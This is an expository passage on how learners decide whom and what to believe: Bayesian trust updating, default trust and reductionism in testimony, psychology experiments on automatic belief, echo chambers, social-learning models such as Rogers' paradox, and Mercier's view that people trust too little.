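A defender of updating on expectations can answer that the strategy is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the right answer if the priors are sound. If 1 duck in 100 is rare and 9 guides in 10 are reliable, then 18 out of 118 is the exact share of reliable guides among those who announce a rare duck. A visitor who thought her guide more likely to be reliable than that would be making a mistake. Likewise, people who lower their opinion of somebody for saying that the Earth is flat are not being closed-minded. Merdes (2018) reaches a similar conclusion in the notes to the simulation code, *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, which is that the strategy fails systematically in uncharitable conditions but can beat a fixed guess if the learner's background knowledge is accurate enough.

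The reply is correct but incomplete. It partly explains the poor results, because the simulated learners weren't following Bayes' rule exactly. They updated after each report, then treated the claim and the source as unrelated when the next one arrived. The first report makes the two related, because if the guide is reliable, the duck he announced must be rare. A visitor who ignores this and reuses the figures from the guide's first yes when the guide repeats it gets a probability of 0.21 that the duck is rare, instead of the correct 0.27.

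The shortcut also makes the order of the reports matter. For a source with r = 0.9 and a = 0.5 and a claim at even odds, the shortcut gives the claim a probability of 0.91 if the source says "yes, yes, no" and 0.74 if it says "yes, no, yes". The right answer is 0.5 in both cases, because a source that contradicts itself can't be reliable in Bovens and Hartmann's sense, so its reports carry no information about the claim.

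Merdes and colleagues reply that the exact method is also flawed, because it gives the same result as considering all the reports at once with the learner's initial trust. The revised trust therefore never affects what the learner concludes, and the effect of a bad initial estimate doesn't fade as reports accumulate. They also doubt that real learners could use the method, because it requires remembering every past report and recalculating from the beginning each time.

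This criticism is fair when a source keeps talking about the same claim, but it is less serious when the source moves on to an unrelated one. The visitor who lowered her trust in her guide to 0.15 over the rare duck can use that figure without error for the next duck he identifies, because the guide is the only thing connecting the two ducks. Revised trust is useful in such cases, and most sources talk about more than one thing.

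The remaining condition is that the priors be sound. The supporter and the opponent of the bypass could both claim to meet it. If they started with the same evidence, at most one of them was entitled to his prior, and they can't find out which by reading more of the newspaper, though they could from a traffic count after the road opens.

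## Where trust starts: default acceptance, checking and circularity

A traffic count would settle an argument about a bypass only for people who trusted whoever did the counting. Others could count the cars themselves, but nobody has time to check more than a few of their beliefs this way.

Suppose a man inherits an old encyclopedia and wonders whether it is any good. He looks up the height of a mountain in Peru and finds the same figure in his atlas. That helps only if the atlas is right, and he trusts the atlas because a geography teacher recommended it. He trusted the teacher because her lessons agreed with the textbooks. His problem can be set out as an argument:

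1. To rate a source by its record, a learner must know which of its claims were true.
2. To judge whether a claim is true, the learner must compare it with beliefs it already holds.
3. Most of those beliefs came from other sources.
4. The learner was entitled to accept those beliefs only if it had already rated the sources or judged the claims.

If these premises had no exceptions, a learner could never start using either policy, because it would have to judge claims before rating sources and rate sources before judging claims.

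Each premise has exceptions. The first is only about ratings based on a track record, and an infant who prefers her mother's word to a stranger's hasn't consulted one. The second doesn't apply to a message that contradicts itself, or to a young sparrow that recognises its own species' song without any experience. The third covers most beliefs, but not all. If the man looks up his own village and finds the church on the wrong side of the river, he can spot the mistake without asking anyone.

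It does follow that a learner has to start with something it didn't get through either policy, such as an inborn preference or the use of its eyes. Whether people may also start by simply believing one another depends on the fourth premise, which philosophers have disputed since the eighteenth century.

### Default trust and its critics

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, rejected the fourth premise in 1764. He thought God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they are told, and that they were entitled to rely on both. On this view, a child is entitled to believe her father without evidence that fathers usually tell the truth. *Default trust* means accepting what one is told unless there is a reason not to.

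Later defenders of default trust have appealed to language instead of God. As Sperber and colleagues explain, David Lewis and Donald Davidson argued that people could not share a language unless they mostly used it truthfully. A child learns what "dog" means because adults tend to say it when a dog is around. Tony Coady and others defend trust in testimony along these lines. Tyler Burge compares testimony with memory. Someone halfway through a long sum can rely on her memory of the earlier steps without first proving that it works. Burge thinks she may likewise accept what she is told if she understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it.

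These arguments support less than Reid wanted. A language can survive if people are honest about everyday things like dogs and dinner, even if they often lie about products like diet pills. Memory can fail too, but its errors don't come from trying to sell something, as a speaker's false claims can.

*Reductionists* accept the fourth premise. They hold that trust in testimony needs support from perception, memory and inference. Hume, the usual example, called testimony "necessary to human life", as Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*. But he thought people were right to rely on it only because they had found that reports usually match the facts.

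Critics reply that nobody has found this out. Coady accused Hume of sliding between one person's experience, which is far too narrow, and the experience of humanity, which each of us knows about only from testimony. The sample of claims that one person checks is biased rather than small. Someone who hears 100 claims a day and checks one of them will have checked about 11,000 after thirty years, and opinion polls use far smaller samples. But she will have checked everyday claims, such as whether the bus was late or whether there was milk in the fridge, and none about medieval kings or the inside of an atom.

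Elizabeth Fricker defends a more modest reductionism, in which a hearer has to show only that this speaker is trustworthy on this occasion, not that testimony in general is reliable. The hearer can do this by watching for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. Fricker allows that children go through a stage of simple trust. This makes her demand easier to meet, but it means that adults judge speakers partly with beliefs they picked up before they began judging anyone.

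In daily life, default trusters and reductionists would mostly act the same way. They differ more over a message from a completely unknown source, such as a note in a bottle, which a default truster may believe and a reductionist should not. Sperber and colleagues object to default trust on more practical grounds, arguing that a person who becomes critical only when the circumstances call for it must somehow notice those circumstances. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street, where people don't fear collisions, but only because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

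### An android that believes what it hears

The computer scientist Antoni Diller has described how a listener might lightly monitor what it is told. In *A Model of Assertion Evaluation* (2002), he imagines an android that looks after an infirm old person. A man comes to the door, says he is from the water company, and warns that there will be no water between midnight and noon. If the android wrongly ignores him, the old person will have nothing to drink. If it believes everything he says, it may let in a burglar.

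Diller's android follows the rule "believe what you hear", which he expands into an ordered list. Each rule but the last gives a reason to reject an assertion, and the last is to believe it. His example has twelve reasons for rejection, including these:

- An actor is saying it during a play.
- The speaker is known to be unreliable, or has some purpose other than telling the truth.
- The speaker makes a lot of meaningless hand movements.
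- The assertion is inconsistent or out of the ordinary.
- It contradicts what the android already knows, or would seriously disrupt its plans.

This is a mixed policy, since some of the rules concern the source and others the content. Diller puts the rules in order, but the order of these twelve can't change the verdict because they all lead to rejection. The android believes an assertion only if none of them applies, so small faults in the rules add up. If each rule wrongly rejected 5 percent of true assertions, independently of the others, the android would accept only 0.95¹², or 54 percent, of the true assertions it heard. An android designed to trust by default can therefore still reject many true assertions.

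Diller knows that his rules are crude. In a story Diller takes from John Locke, a king of Siam refused to believe a Dutch diplomat who said that lakes in the Netherlands froze hard enough to walk on. When fire broke out at King's Cross Underground station in London in 1987, some passengers died because they ignored warnings that would have required them to change their plans. Diller therefore lets the android amend its rules. After hearing about King's Cross, for example, it might add the exception "unless there is a reasonable chance that rejecting this will cost me my life".

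The android makes these amendments in a second, slower stage, when it also investigates a few of its beliefs thoroughly. Diller's *Everyday Belief-Acquisition* illustrates the two stages with James Watson's account of the discovery of the structure of DNA. Watson's colleague Jerry Donohue told him that one of his models would not work. Watson took this seriously because Donohue was a great authority on hydrogen bonds and, in six months of sharing an office, had never held forth on a subject he knew nothing about. These were good reasons for Watson to worry, but he and Francis Crick could hardly have put them in their scientific paper, which needed arguments about the molecule.

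The same circularity arises in the android's own checks, which depend on things it has been told. If it asks to see the man's identification because of recent burglaries, it knows about the burglaries only from the news. If it distrusts Jones about distances, that may be because Green told it that Jones exaggerates them. Diller accepts this, and points out that even a thorough check of one statement means taking many others for granted. Default trust gives the android enough beliefs to run its checks, but it also lets a burglar supply some of them in advance. He could call on Monday, posing as a friendly neighbour, and mention that the water company has stopped issuing identity cards, a remark so ordinary that none of the twelve rules need apply to it.

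### Whether people believe first and check afterwards

Some psychologists think that people automatically accept whatever they understand, so their default trust doesn't depend on following a rule. Daniel Gilbert's experiments with invented Hopi words, described earlier, are the best-known evidence. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) took this idea from Spinoza. Descartes, by contrast, thought that people could understand an idea before deciding whether to accept it.

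To test the two theories against each other, Gilbert and colleagues showed 35 students 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor". On some trials, a distracting tone sounded three quarters of a second after the word "true" or "false" appeared, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. If Spinoza was right, the distraction should harm memory for false statements but not for true ones. The table gives the percentage of statements that students later remembered correctly and the percentage they reversed, calling a true statement false or a false one true.

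| Statement | Correct, no tone | Correct, with tone | Reversed, no tone | Reversed, with tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 55 | 58 | 22 | 17 |
| False | 55 | 35 | 21 | 33 |

The tone affected memory for the false statements, as Spinoza's theory predicts. When students mistook a statement they had never seen for one they had, they called it false more often than true, so they weren't just saying "true" whenever they were lost. But the effect is modest. Even with the tone, students remembered only 33 percent of the false statements as true, up from 21 percent without it. That rise was not quite statistically significant, and each student saw only two interrupted false statements.

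In a follow-up, *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert and two colleagues gave people false information about a criminal defendant. People who were distracted while reading tended to believe it and used it when they recommended a sentence.

*Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) reproduced Gilbert's evidence of automatic acceptance, but only for statements that are uninformative if false. In the experiment, 20 students saw a series of faces, each with a statement marked true or false of that person. Interruption made students misremember false statements such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast". It had no such effect on statements such as "this person owns a television", which are informative if false because someone without a television is unusual.

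In a second experiment, Hasson and colleagues tested whether people believe a statement before learning whether it is true. Students read, for instance, that a man thinks things turn out for the best, and then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. Someone who believes the statement should quickly recognise "optimist". Students were faster when they knew the statement was true than when they didn't yet know whether it was, which is hard to explain if they had believed it automatically.

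In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true more often than the reverse when the statements were plausible, but made the opposite mistake more often when they were implausible. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) point out in *Plausibility matters* that Gilbert's theory gives plausibility no role in the first step.

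The theory still has defenders. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, argue that people accept claims quickly and effortlessly but reject them through a separate, tiring process. They point out that repetition makes people rate even "The Earth is a perfect square" as more true, and that a warning label on a false headline works better after the headline than alongside it. They think a reader who has to take in a headline and a warning together doesn't have enough attention left to reject anything. This account fits the evidence about labels better than it fits a spelling experiment by Richter and colleagues, which Mazzarella and Vaccargiu (2024) describe in *Communication*. People were slower to approve the spelling of a word if it completed a sentence they believed to be false. They had no reason to assess the sentence, so they seem to have assessed it without trying.

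Mazzarella and Vaccargiu consider the debate far from settled. The evidence seems to favour the view that people check claims quickly, rather than accepting them blindly or assessing them carefully. This check catches obvious falsehoods but needs attention to catch the rest. How people respond in the first second after hearing a claim wouldn't, however, show that they are entitled to go on believing it.

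### Checking what is cheap to check

Even infants can get out of this circle. Mazzarella and Vaccargiu describe an experiment in which children aged 12 to 15 months looked for a toy while an adult repeatedly pointed to the wrong one of two containers. When the adult admitted that she didn't know where the toy was, the share of children who followed her fell from 87 percent on the first trial to 33 percent on the fourth. The children began by trusting her without any particular grounds, and trusted her less after looking in the container and not finding the toy.

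The man with the encyclopedia can do the same by looking up ten things he knows at first hand, such as facts about his village and his trade. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that 95 percent of the entries are right and that only 60 percent are. If all ten are correct, the odds that he owns the more accurate kind of encyclopedia are (0.95/0.6)¹⁰, or about 99 to 1. With one mistake, they would be about 8 to 1. He can then extend this trust to claims that would be hard to check, such as the height of the mountain in Peru.

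A dishonest source can exploit this method by being truthful about claims that are easy to check. A fraudulent investment adviser, for example, pays the first small dividends on time. Checking claims at random is a defence because the source can't predict which ones will be checked. If 1 claim in 20 is a lie, 20 random checks have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one lie, and 60 have a 95 percent chance. But the sample has to include some claims that are hard to check, or the adviser can keep all his lies among those.

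A learner with several sources may need only a few checks. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cath separately answer 100 yes-or-no questions on a subject the learner knows nothing about. Ann and Bob agree on 74 answers, Ann and Cath on 66, and Bob and Cath on 62. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their chances of being right are a and b, and their mistakes are independent, they should agree on a proportion ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions. Only two sets of figures fit all three pairs. Either Ann is right 90 percent of the time, Bob 80 and Cath 70, or Ann is right 10 percent of the time, Bob 20 and Cath 30.

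Agreement alone isn't enough to choose between these two possibilities, because the pattern of agreement would be the same if every right answer were wrong and every wrong answer right. A mild presumption that people are right more often than wrong would be enough, and it is a much weaker default than Reid's. Checking an answer would also be enough. If yes and no are equally common, looking up a single answer on which all three agree shifts the odds between the two possibilities by a factor of 84.

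Hu and Ho (2024), in *Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of a listener who wants to know whether avocado is healthy. She has no experience of avocado, but she and her source both have some experience of broccoli. The source rates both foods. She doesn't know how much experience it has, whether it wants to inform her, or whether it wants to push her towards or away from either food. She uses its rating of broccoli to work out which kind of source it is, and then decides how much to believe about avocado. The model's key prediction is that judging credibility rationally requires "some kernel of shared knowledge" (Hu and Ho, 2024, in their summary of the model, *Common sense reasoning about credibility*).

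In their simulations, a listener who has had only good experiences of broccoli gives more credibility to a source that gives it the top rating, while a listener with mixed experiences gives more credibility to moderate ratings and less to extreme ones. Both responses are reasonable, but they lead listeners to misjudge sources when their own experience is unrepresentative. If the first listener has merely been lucky with broccoli, she will give less credibility to an honest expert who gives it a middling rating.

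Hu and Ho's model also assumes that a source's knowledge and helpfulness are the same for both vegetables, while its bias can differ. Their simulations can't test this assumption, and it is false for many sources. Suppose the man is 99 percent sure that his encyclopedia is reliable about villages like his. He thinks there is an even chance that its reliability is the same for Peru, and if it isn't, his confidence about Peru stays at its original 50 percent. He should then be about 75 percent sure that it is reliable about Peru, and checking a thousand more villages would hardly change that.

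Whether reliability carries over from one topic to another depends on what produced it. If one careful editor verified every entry, accurate entries on villages are good evidence that the entries on mountains are accurate too, but not if a local vicar wrote the entry on the village. Honesty probably carries over between topics more easily than knowledge does, until the speaker reaches a topic where they would gain by lying. The children who asked one person for names and another for repairs already made some allowance for differences between topics. The man could do so too, by asking a friend who has been to Peru to check a few of the entries.

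### Two experts and a crack in the wall

Checking is hardest when the learner can't understand the claims. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise (including qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

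Suppose a homeowner finds a crack in her wall. One engineer tells her the house is sinking and needs new foundations. Another says the clay underneath shrinks every summer and the crack will close by February.

She can't assess what they say about clay. She may notice that one of them answers every objection while the other changes the subject. Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence of expertise, but the first engineer may just be a quick talker. She could ask more engineers, but Goldman warns against simply counting them, because followers who would repeat whatever their teacher said add no evidence beyond his word, much like the guides who had all read the same notice. If she looks at qualifications instead, she has to trust whoever awarded them.

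Interests are easier for an outsider to understand. If the first engineer's firm lays foundations, the outsider has a reason to be careful about a warning that the house is sinking. That isn't a reason to think the house is safe, because the engineer could profit from the work and still be right.

An engineer's track record is the homeowner's best way out of the circularity, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can judge later. In Goldman's example, a novice can't follow the calculations that predict an eclipse but can see whether it happens. The homeowner can likewise make two pencil marks across the crack and measure the gap every month. If it closes by February, as the second engineer predicted, she has evidence that he is reliable without having to understand clay. One success could be luck, so she might also ask the neighbours how his forecasts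 for their walls turned out. None of this helps if the house needs repairs before February.

### When early distrust prevents correction

The homeowner can recover from a bad first guess because she is willing to listen to both engineers. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people who have lost that option. Someone in an *epistemic bubble* doesn't hear the other side, perhaps because all her friends read the same newspaper, while someone in an *echo chamber* may hear from the other side every day but has learned to distrust it.

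Bubbles and echo chambers need different remedies. Showing a person in a bubble what she has missed may be enough to get her out of it, but showing the same material to a member of an echo chamber can strengthen his beliefs, especially if his leaders have told him to expect it. Suppose they have said that outsiders will call them liars. If he thinks outsiders would do so whether or not the leaders were lying, the accusation is no evidence against them. It may even look like a successful prediction and improve their track record.

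Checking claims that are easy to verify may not show which source to trust. A group member who tests his leaders' predictions about what outsiders will say may find the predictions right every time, but the outsiders would have predicted the same thing. A check can help him choose between two sources only if they lead him to expect different results.

Nguyen points out that a member of an echo chamber needn't be lazy or stupid. A child who grows up in one, trusting her parents and teachers no more than other children do, can reason carefully from what they tell her and still end up rejecting every source that could correct her, because they taught her to trust nobody else. Nguyen suggests that she would have to suspend her beliefs and start again, giving insiders and outsiders the same initial trust. This resembles Descartes's project of doubting everything, except that she may rely on other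 people while she rebuilds her beliefs.

Few people would do that without a reason to doubt those they grew up with. Nguyen's example is Derek Black, who grew up as a prominent young white nationalist in the United States. At college, a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, invited him to Shabbat dinners, which Black kept attending, and he eventually renounced the movement. Nguyen thinks that Stevenson's kindness gave Black grounds to trust him. Black could not easily have checked the movement's claims about history or genetics at dinner, but he could see how one of its supposed enemies treated him.

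## Why the better policy depends on the environment

Derek Black gained by trusting somebody his own side had warned him about, but a pensioner who is equally open to a stranger with an investment tip may lose her savings. Valiant writes that the best policy for belief choice "appears to depend on the environment in which the individual operates". He offers this as an observation, without proof, and concludes that if no policy is best everywhere, no single test can rank people or machines by how clever they are.

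### A thousand messages

In an invented example, a learner receives 500 messages from source A, of which 90 percent are true, and 500 from source B, of which half are true. She can accept everything from A and nothing from B, check every message against what she already knows regardless of its source, or accept only the messages from A that pass her check. In a field she knows well, her check passes 90 percent of true messages and 20 percent of false ones. In an unfamiliar field, it passes only 40 percent of true messages and 30 percent of false ones.

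A person gains one point for each true claim she accepts. For each false claim she accepts, she loses one point if she is collecting trivia for a pub quiz, and ten if she is learning which mushrooms are safe to eat.

| Policy | Truths accepted | Falsehoods accepted | Score, trivia | Score, mushrooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only A | 450 | 50 | 400 | −50 |
| Content check, familiar field | 630 | 60 | 570 | 30 |
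| Both tests, familiar field | 405 | 10 | 395 | 305 |
| Content check, unfamiliar field | 280 | 90 | 190 | −620 |
| Both tests, unfamiliar field | 180 | 15 | 165 | 30 |

For trivia in a familiar field, she should judge claims by content. Requiring both tests is the worst of the three policies there because it rejects so many truths. For trivia in an unfamiliar field, she should judge claims by source. For claims about mushrooms, she should require both tests. If the field is unfamiliar, using either test alone would leave her worse off than believing nobody.

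Now suppose somebody sends her another 200 messages, all false, with A's name forged on them.

| Policy | Truths accepted | Falsehoods accepted | Score, trivia | Score, mushrooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only A | 450 | 250 | 200 | −2,050 |
| Content check, familiar field | 630 | 100 | 530 | −370 |
| Both tests, familiar field | 405 | 50 | 355 | −95 |
| Content check, unfamiliar field | 280 | 150 | 130 | −1,220 |
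| Both tests, unfamiliar field | 180 | 75 | 105 | −570 |

The source policy loses half its score for trivia but still beats the alternatives in an unfamiliar field. For mushrooms, every policy in the table now does harm, so she should buy them from a shop instead of relying on any of these policies.

A reader of the Bayesian argument might object that one policy is best in all these cases: estimate how likely each message is to be true, and accept it if the odds justify the risk. If accepting a falsehood loses L points, the policy accepts any message whose probability of being true is above L/(1 + L), which is 50 percent for trivia and about 91 percent for mushrooms. In the familiar field, before the forgeries, a message that passes her check is 98 percent likely to be true if it comes from A and 82 percent if it comes from B. For messages that fail, the figures are 53 percent for A and 11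 percent for B. For trivia she should therefore reject only messages from B that fail, which scores 575 and beats every policy in the first table. For mushrooms she should accept only messages from A that pass.

The objection is right, but the rule works only if the learner knows those percentages, which depend on her environment. After the forgeries arrive, a message in A's name that passes her check is only 89 percent likely to be true. That is slightly too low to justify eating a mushroom, but if she doesn't know about the forger, she will still think the figure is 98 percent and keep eating. Valiant's claim therefore holds for any fixed policy. A flexible policy is an exception only to the extent that the learner can tell which environment she is in.

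The tables also assume that her check works equally well on messages from A, B and the forger, but it may not. If A is a careful publisher whose editor has already removed the implausible falsehoods, the remaining ones will be unusually plausible. If her check passed 60 percent of them instead of 20, requiring both tests in the familiar field before the forgeries would have let in 30 falsehoods instead of 10, and her mushroom score would have been 105 instead of 305.

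### Cost, reach and surprise

The scores don't include the effort of applying each policy. Judging the two sources takes the learner two decisions, but checking every message takes a thousand. For trivia in a familiar field, the content policy scored 170 points more than the source policy, so checking every message stops being worthwhile if the effort of each check is equivalent to losing more than 0.17 of a point.

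Szegőfi and Heintz argue in *Institutions of epistemic vigilance* that relying on newspapers saves readers the work of checking each source themselves. When a newspaper reports that a businessman is suspected of murder, a reporter has questioned the police and looked for other witnesses, and an editor has decided whether the evidence supports the story. A reader who trusts the newspaper only has to monitor its reliability, rather than that of every witness and police officer. This helps most on subjects such as medicine, where the reader would judge the evidence badly.

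Counting each truth as one point also ignores which truths each policy loses. The source policy rejects 250 truths from B, which may be about anything. The content check in a familiar field rejects only 70, but these are the ones that looked wrong to her, including any that would have corrected her mistakes. If ten of those were worth 50 points each, the content policy would have lost 500 points on them instead of the 10 that the table counts.

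### What a deceiver has to fake

The victim's policy determines what a deceiver needs to mislead a person, or an AI agent that reads messages on a person's behalf. Under a source policy, the deceiver needs a trusted identity or a reputation. He can steal an identity in an afternoon and attach any message to it. A reputation takes longer because he has to earn it by being useful, and he can usually exploit it only once. Under a content policy, he needs only a plausible story, and he can send the same one to a million people under any name.

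A lie can do a lot of harm even when it fits what the victim already believes. Suppose a company's accountant receives an email saying that a supplier has changed banks and wants its next payment sent to the new account. Companies do change banks, so she can't detect the fraud from the content, but she could expose it by ringing the supplier on a number she already had. Now suppose somebody breaks into her boss's email account and uses it to tell her to buy £5,000 of gift cards and send the codes. Checking the sender's address wouldn't help because the address is real, but the request itself should make her suspicious.

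If a learner insists on both tests, a deceiver has to pass both, and some deceivers can. If the forger in the example wrote stories that passed the familiar-field check as often as truths do, the learner would still accept 180 of his 200 stories. Her trivia score would fall to 215 and her mushroom score to −1,495.

Learners are safest with cues that only an honest sender can produce. In an interview, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, the psychologist describes how some gazelles leap on the spot when they see wild dogs, which shows that they are fit enough to outrun them. The dogs can rely on this because a sick or lame gazelle couldn't do it. Accents work a little like this too. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, note that an unfamiliar way of speaking is hard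 to imitate convincingly, so it can mark who belongs to a group. A name at the bottom of an email is a much poorer cue, because typing somebody else's name is as easy as typing one's own.

### When copying stops paying

Researchers who study social learning (learning by watching or dealing with others) have compared policies across environments since the 1980s. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the theory, distinguish *content bias*, a tendency to adopt something because of what it is, from *model bias*, a tendency to adopt it because of who the "model", or person copied, is.

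Content bias in this sense needn't have much to do with truth. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that when people retell a story one after another, negative, social and stereotype-confirming details survive best. Berl and colleagues compared content bias with prestige bias by having 196 British and American volunteers, 33 of whom were later excluded, listen to two invented creation stories. Each volunteer heard one in a high-prestige accent and the other in a low-prestige one, then retold the stories after a memory task of about five minutes. People remembered somewhat more from the prestigious speaker, but several kinds of content mattered more, including social information, information about survival and anything that provoked negative emotions. Prestige seemed to matter most when the content lacked such features. That fits the idea of a source policy as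 a fallback, but the experiment measured what people remembered, which can differ from what they believed.

The best-known result in the theory concerns learners with no policy. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers compared people who learn for themselves with people who copy somebody at random. In an invented example, finding the right food is worth 10 points. Learning alone always works but loses 4 points to time and stomach aches, which leaves 6. Copying someone from last season avoids this loss, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that the world has since changed and made all the old behaviour wrong.

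Let q be the share of people who copy and c the chance that a copier is right. A copier is right if the world hasn't changed and the person copied was right. That person was either an independent learner, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability c. In the long run, therefore,

c = 0.9((1 − q) + qc), which gives c = 0.9(1 − q) / (1 − 0.9q).

| Share who copy | Copier's average score | Independent learner's score |
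| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost nobody | 9.0 | 6 |
| Half | 8.2 | 6 |
| Five in six | 6.0 | 6 |
| Nine in ten | 4.7 | 6 |

Copying spreads as long as copiers score higher than people who learn alone, and stops spreading when five people in six are copying. Everyone then scores 6, the same as before anyone copied, a result known as *Rogers' paradox*. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) attributes the paradox to the fact that copiers depend on independent learners for fresh information but also replace them.

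*Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* criticises the model for its oversimplified agents, who either always copy or never do. Suppose instead that everyone copies first, notices whether the food makes them ill, and learns alone only if it does, which lowers their score. If noticing doesn't lower the score, everyone ends each season with the right food, so copying works 9 times in 10 and the average score rises to 9.6. These learners do better because they verify what they copy, in Valiant's sense of verification.

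Choosing whom to copy can also help. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) simulates people who can learn alone, from one another or from several AI systems that have themselves learned from people. When people chose well among the possible teachers, the whole population did better and the paradox disappeared. In *A demographic theory of similarity-biased social learning*, learners prefer to copy people who share a visible marker with them, as the lost visitor might by asking someone with her accent. This makes the population more accurate, but only up to a limit set by how closely the marker correlates with being right.

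### The tournament

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) describes a tournament that offered €10,000 for the best strategy for learning in a changing world. The 104 entries competed in a simulation with 100 possible behaviours, each with a different value that could change at any time. In each round, an agent could try a new behaviour and learn its exact value, observe another agent's behaviour with some risk of error, or use a behaviour it already knew. Agents earned something only when they used a behaviour they already knew. They died at random, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited their strategy. The ten best entries from a round of pairwise contests met in a final.

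The tournament's winner, *discountmachine*, and the runner-up both learned almost entirely by copying, although most existing theory had predicted that a mixture of copying and independent learning would do best. Copying was worthwhile even though 53 percent of all observations in the first stage taught the agent no new behaviour, usually because it already knew the one it saw. When the organisers rewrote the winner so that it could learn only independently, it came last in the final.

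Copying worked because agents mostly used the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that had already been selected for their value. The tournament drew its values from an exponential distribution, in which most behaviours are worth little and a few are worth a lot. If a random behaviour is worth 10 points on average, the best of three is worth an average of 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 18, so copying an agent that has tried only three behaviours nearly doubles the expected value.

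The two leading entries also trusted old information less. If a behaviour was worth w when the agent learned about it i rounds ago, an average behaviour is worth m, and values change with probability p per round, they estimated its present worth as

w(1 − p)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ).

For example, suppose a behaviour was worth 20 when the agent saw it ten rounds ago. If the average value is 5 and a tenth of values change each round, there is a 35 percent chance that the behaviour's value hasn't changed, so the agent's estimate is about 10. The estimate would be higher if values changed more slowly.

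The top two tournament entries changed places when the environment was more stable. The winner dominated a version of itself that could learn only alone, unless values had at least about a 50 percent chance of changing each round. Its success also depended on its competitors. Rendell and colleagues found that the strategies that did best in the tournament tended to produce the poorest populations when everyone used them, as in Rogers' model, because copiers rely on other agents' discoveries.

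These models mostly concern copied behaviour, so their results apply less well to belief. Somebody who eats a mushroom has a much stronger reason to be right about it than somebody who says it is edible. People can pass on a rumour without testing it or losing anything if it is false, so false rumours are filtered out less reliably than bad choices of food. Agents in the tournament also couldn't lie. They made random copying errors, which a learner can tolerate far better than deliberate ones. Nor could they recognise one another, so nobody could enter a strategy of copying particular individuals. Finally, many beliefs, such as those about dinosaurs, hardly ever affect what most people do, so people get no payoff to learn from.

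One later finding does suggest something about belief. Researchers have described at least 26 strategies that people use for learning from others, such as copying the majority or copying the successful. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that people needn't be born with each of these, because ordinary learning from reward can teach them which strategy works where they live. Someone who learns this way could cope with Valiant's problem by changing policy when the environment changes, provided that the environment gives them feedback when they are wrong.

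### Whether people trust too little

Mercier thinks that people already reject far more than they should. In his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues against the common view that humans are gullible. Like Sperber and colleagues, he starts from the premise that communication has to benefit listeners, and he doesn't think our ancestors started out gullible and slowly learned to doubt. Chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to help them find something. Humans accept far more information from one another, and they can do so because they check what they hear. Mercier calls this *open vigilance*.

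Mercier told Freethink, in *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, that the main problem in the modern world is that "we don't accept enough new information". People who believe that a vaccine will kill them have nearly always heard that it won't, but didn't believe it.

Mistaken distrust also lasts longer than mistaken trust. Someone who trusts a dishonest garage learns of the mistake when the car breaks down and goes elsewhere, but someone who wrongly avoids an honest one may never learn that it was honest. In an interview with Upworthy Science, *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, Mercier similarly says that people who refuse to trust miss chances to learn whom they could have trusted.

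Some experiments support him. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* notes that several independent research groups have found that people copy less than would be best for them. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, 225 people took a 100-question quiz and could copy other players. When players could see signs of who was doing well, those who copied more scored higher. Yet 68 people never copied, and only 19 copied on more than half the questions. This is fair evidence that people neglect good advice, but no one in the quiz had a reason to mislead anyone.

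The usual objection is that people believe absurd things. Harkness (2020) reports that people kept asking Mercier about flat-earthers and Nazi voters while he was developing the argument. He answers that Nazi propaganda failed to win over most Germans, and that flat-earthers keep their belief separate from the rest of their lives. In the interview about gullibility, he calls such beliefs *reflective*, meaning that people may hold them sincerely but seldom act on them. For example, someone with first-hand evidence that her government was murdering people would be frightened and keep quiet, whereas conspiracy theorists often publish their claims.

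That answer doesn't cover parents who refuse vaccines, since they do act, and Mercier explains them differently. Some people have opposed vaccination in every society studied, but their reasons vary enormously. Two centuries ago, they said smallpox inoculation would turn people into cows, and more recently they have said vaccines cause autism or infertility. If these stories caused the fear, we would expect it to come and go with them. Mercier thinks the fear comes first, from an understandable reluctance to inject a healthy baby with something connected with a disease, and that people then adopt whatever justification is circulating. On this account, the parents' main error is to reject what doctors tell them.

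This seems plausible for vaccines, but accepting too much can be hard to distinguish from rejecting too much. Anyone who has heard both sides and believes the wrong one has both accepted a falsehood and rejected a truth, so we can't tell which tendency is to blame by counting errors. Mercier needs evidence about whether the acceptance or the rejection came first, and he won't have it for every belief.

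He could also be wrong about which errors do more damage, even if he is right about how often people err in each direction. In the mushroom example, a learner who rejects nine truths to avoid one falsehood makes more mistakes than she prevents but still comes out ahead. Similarly, most people who hang up on an unexpected but real call from their bank lose a few minutes, while a person who stays on the line with a scammer may lose everything in the account.

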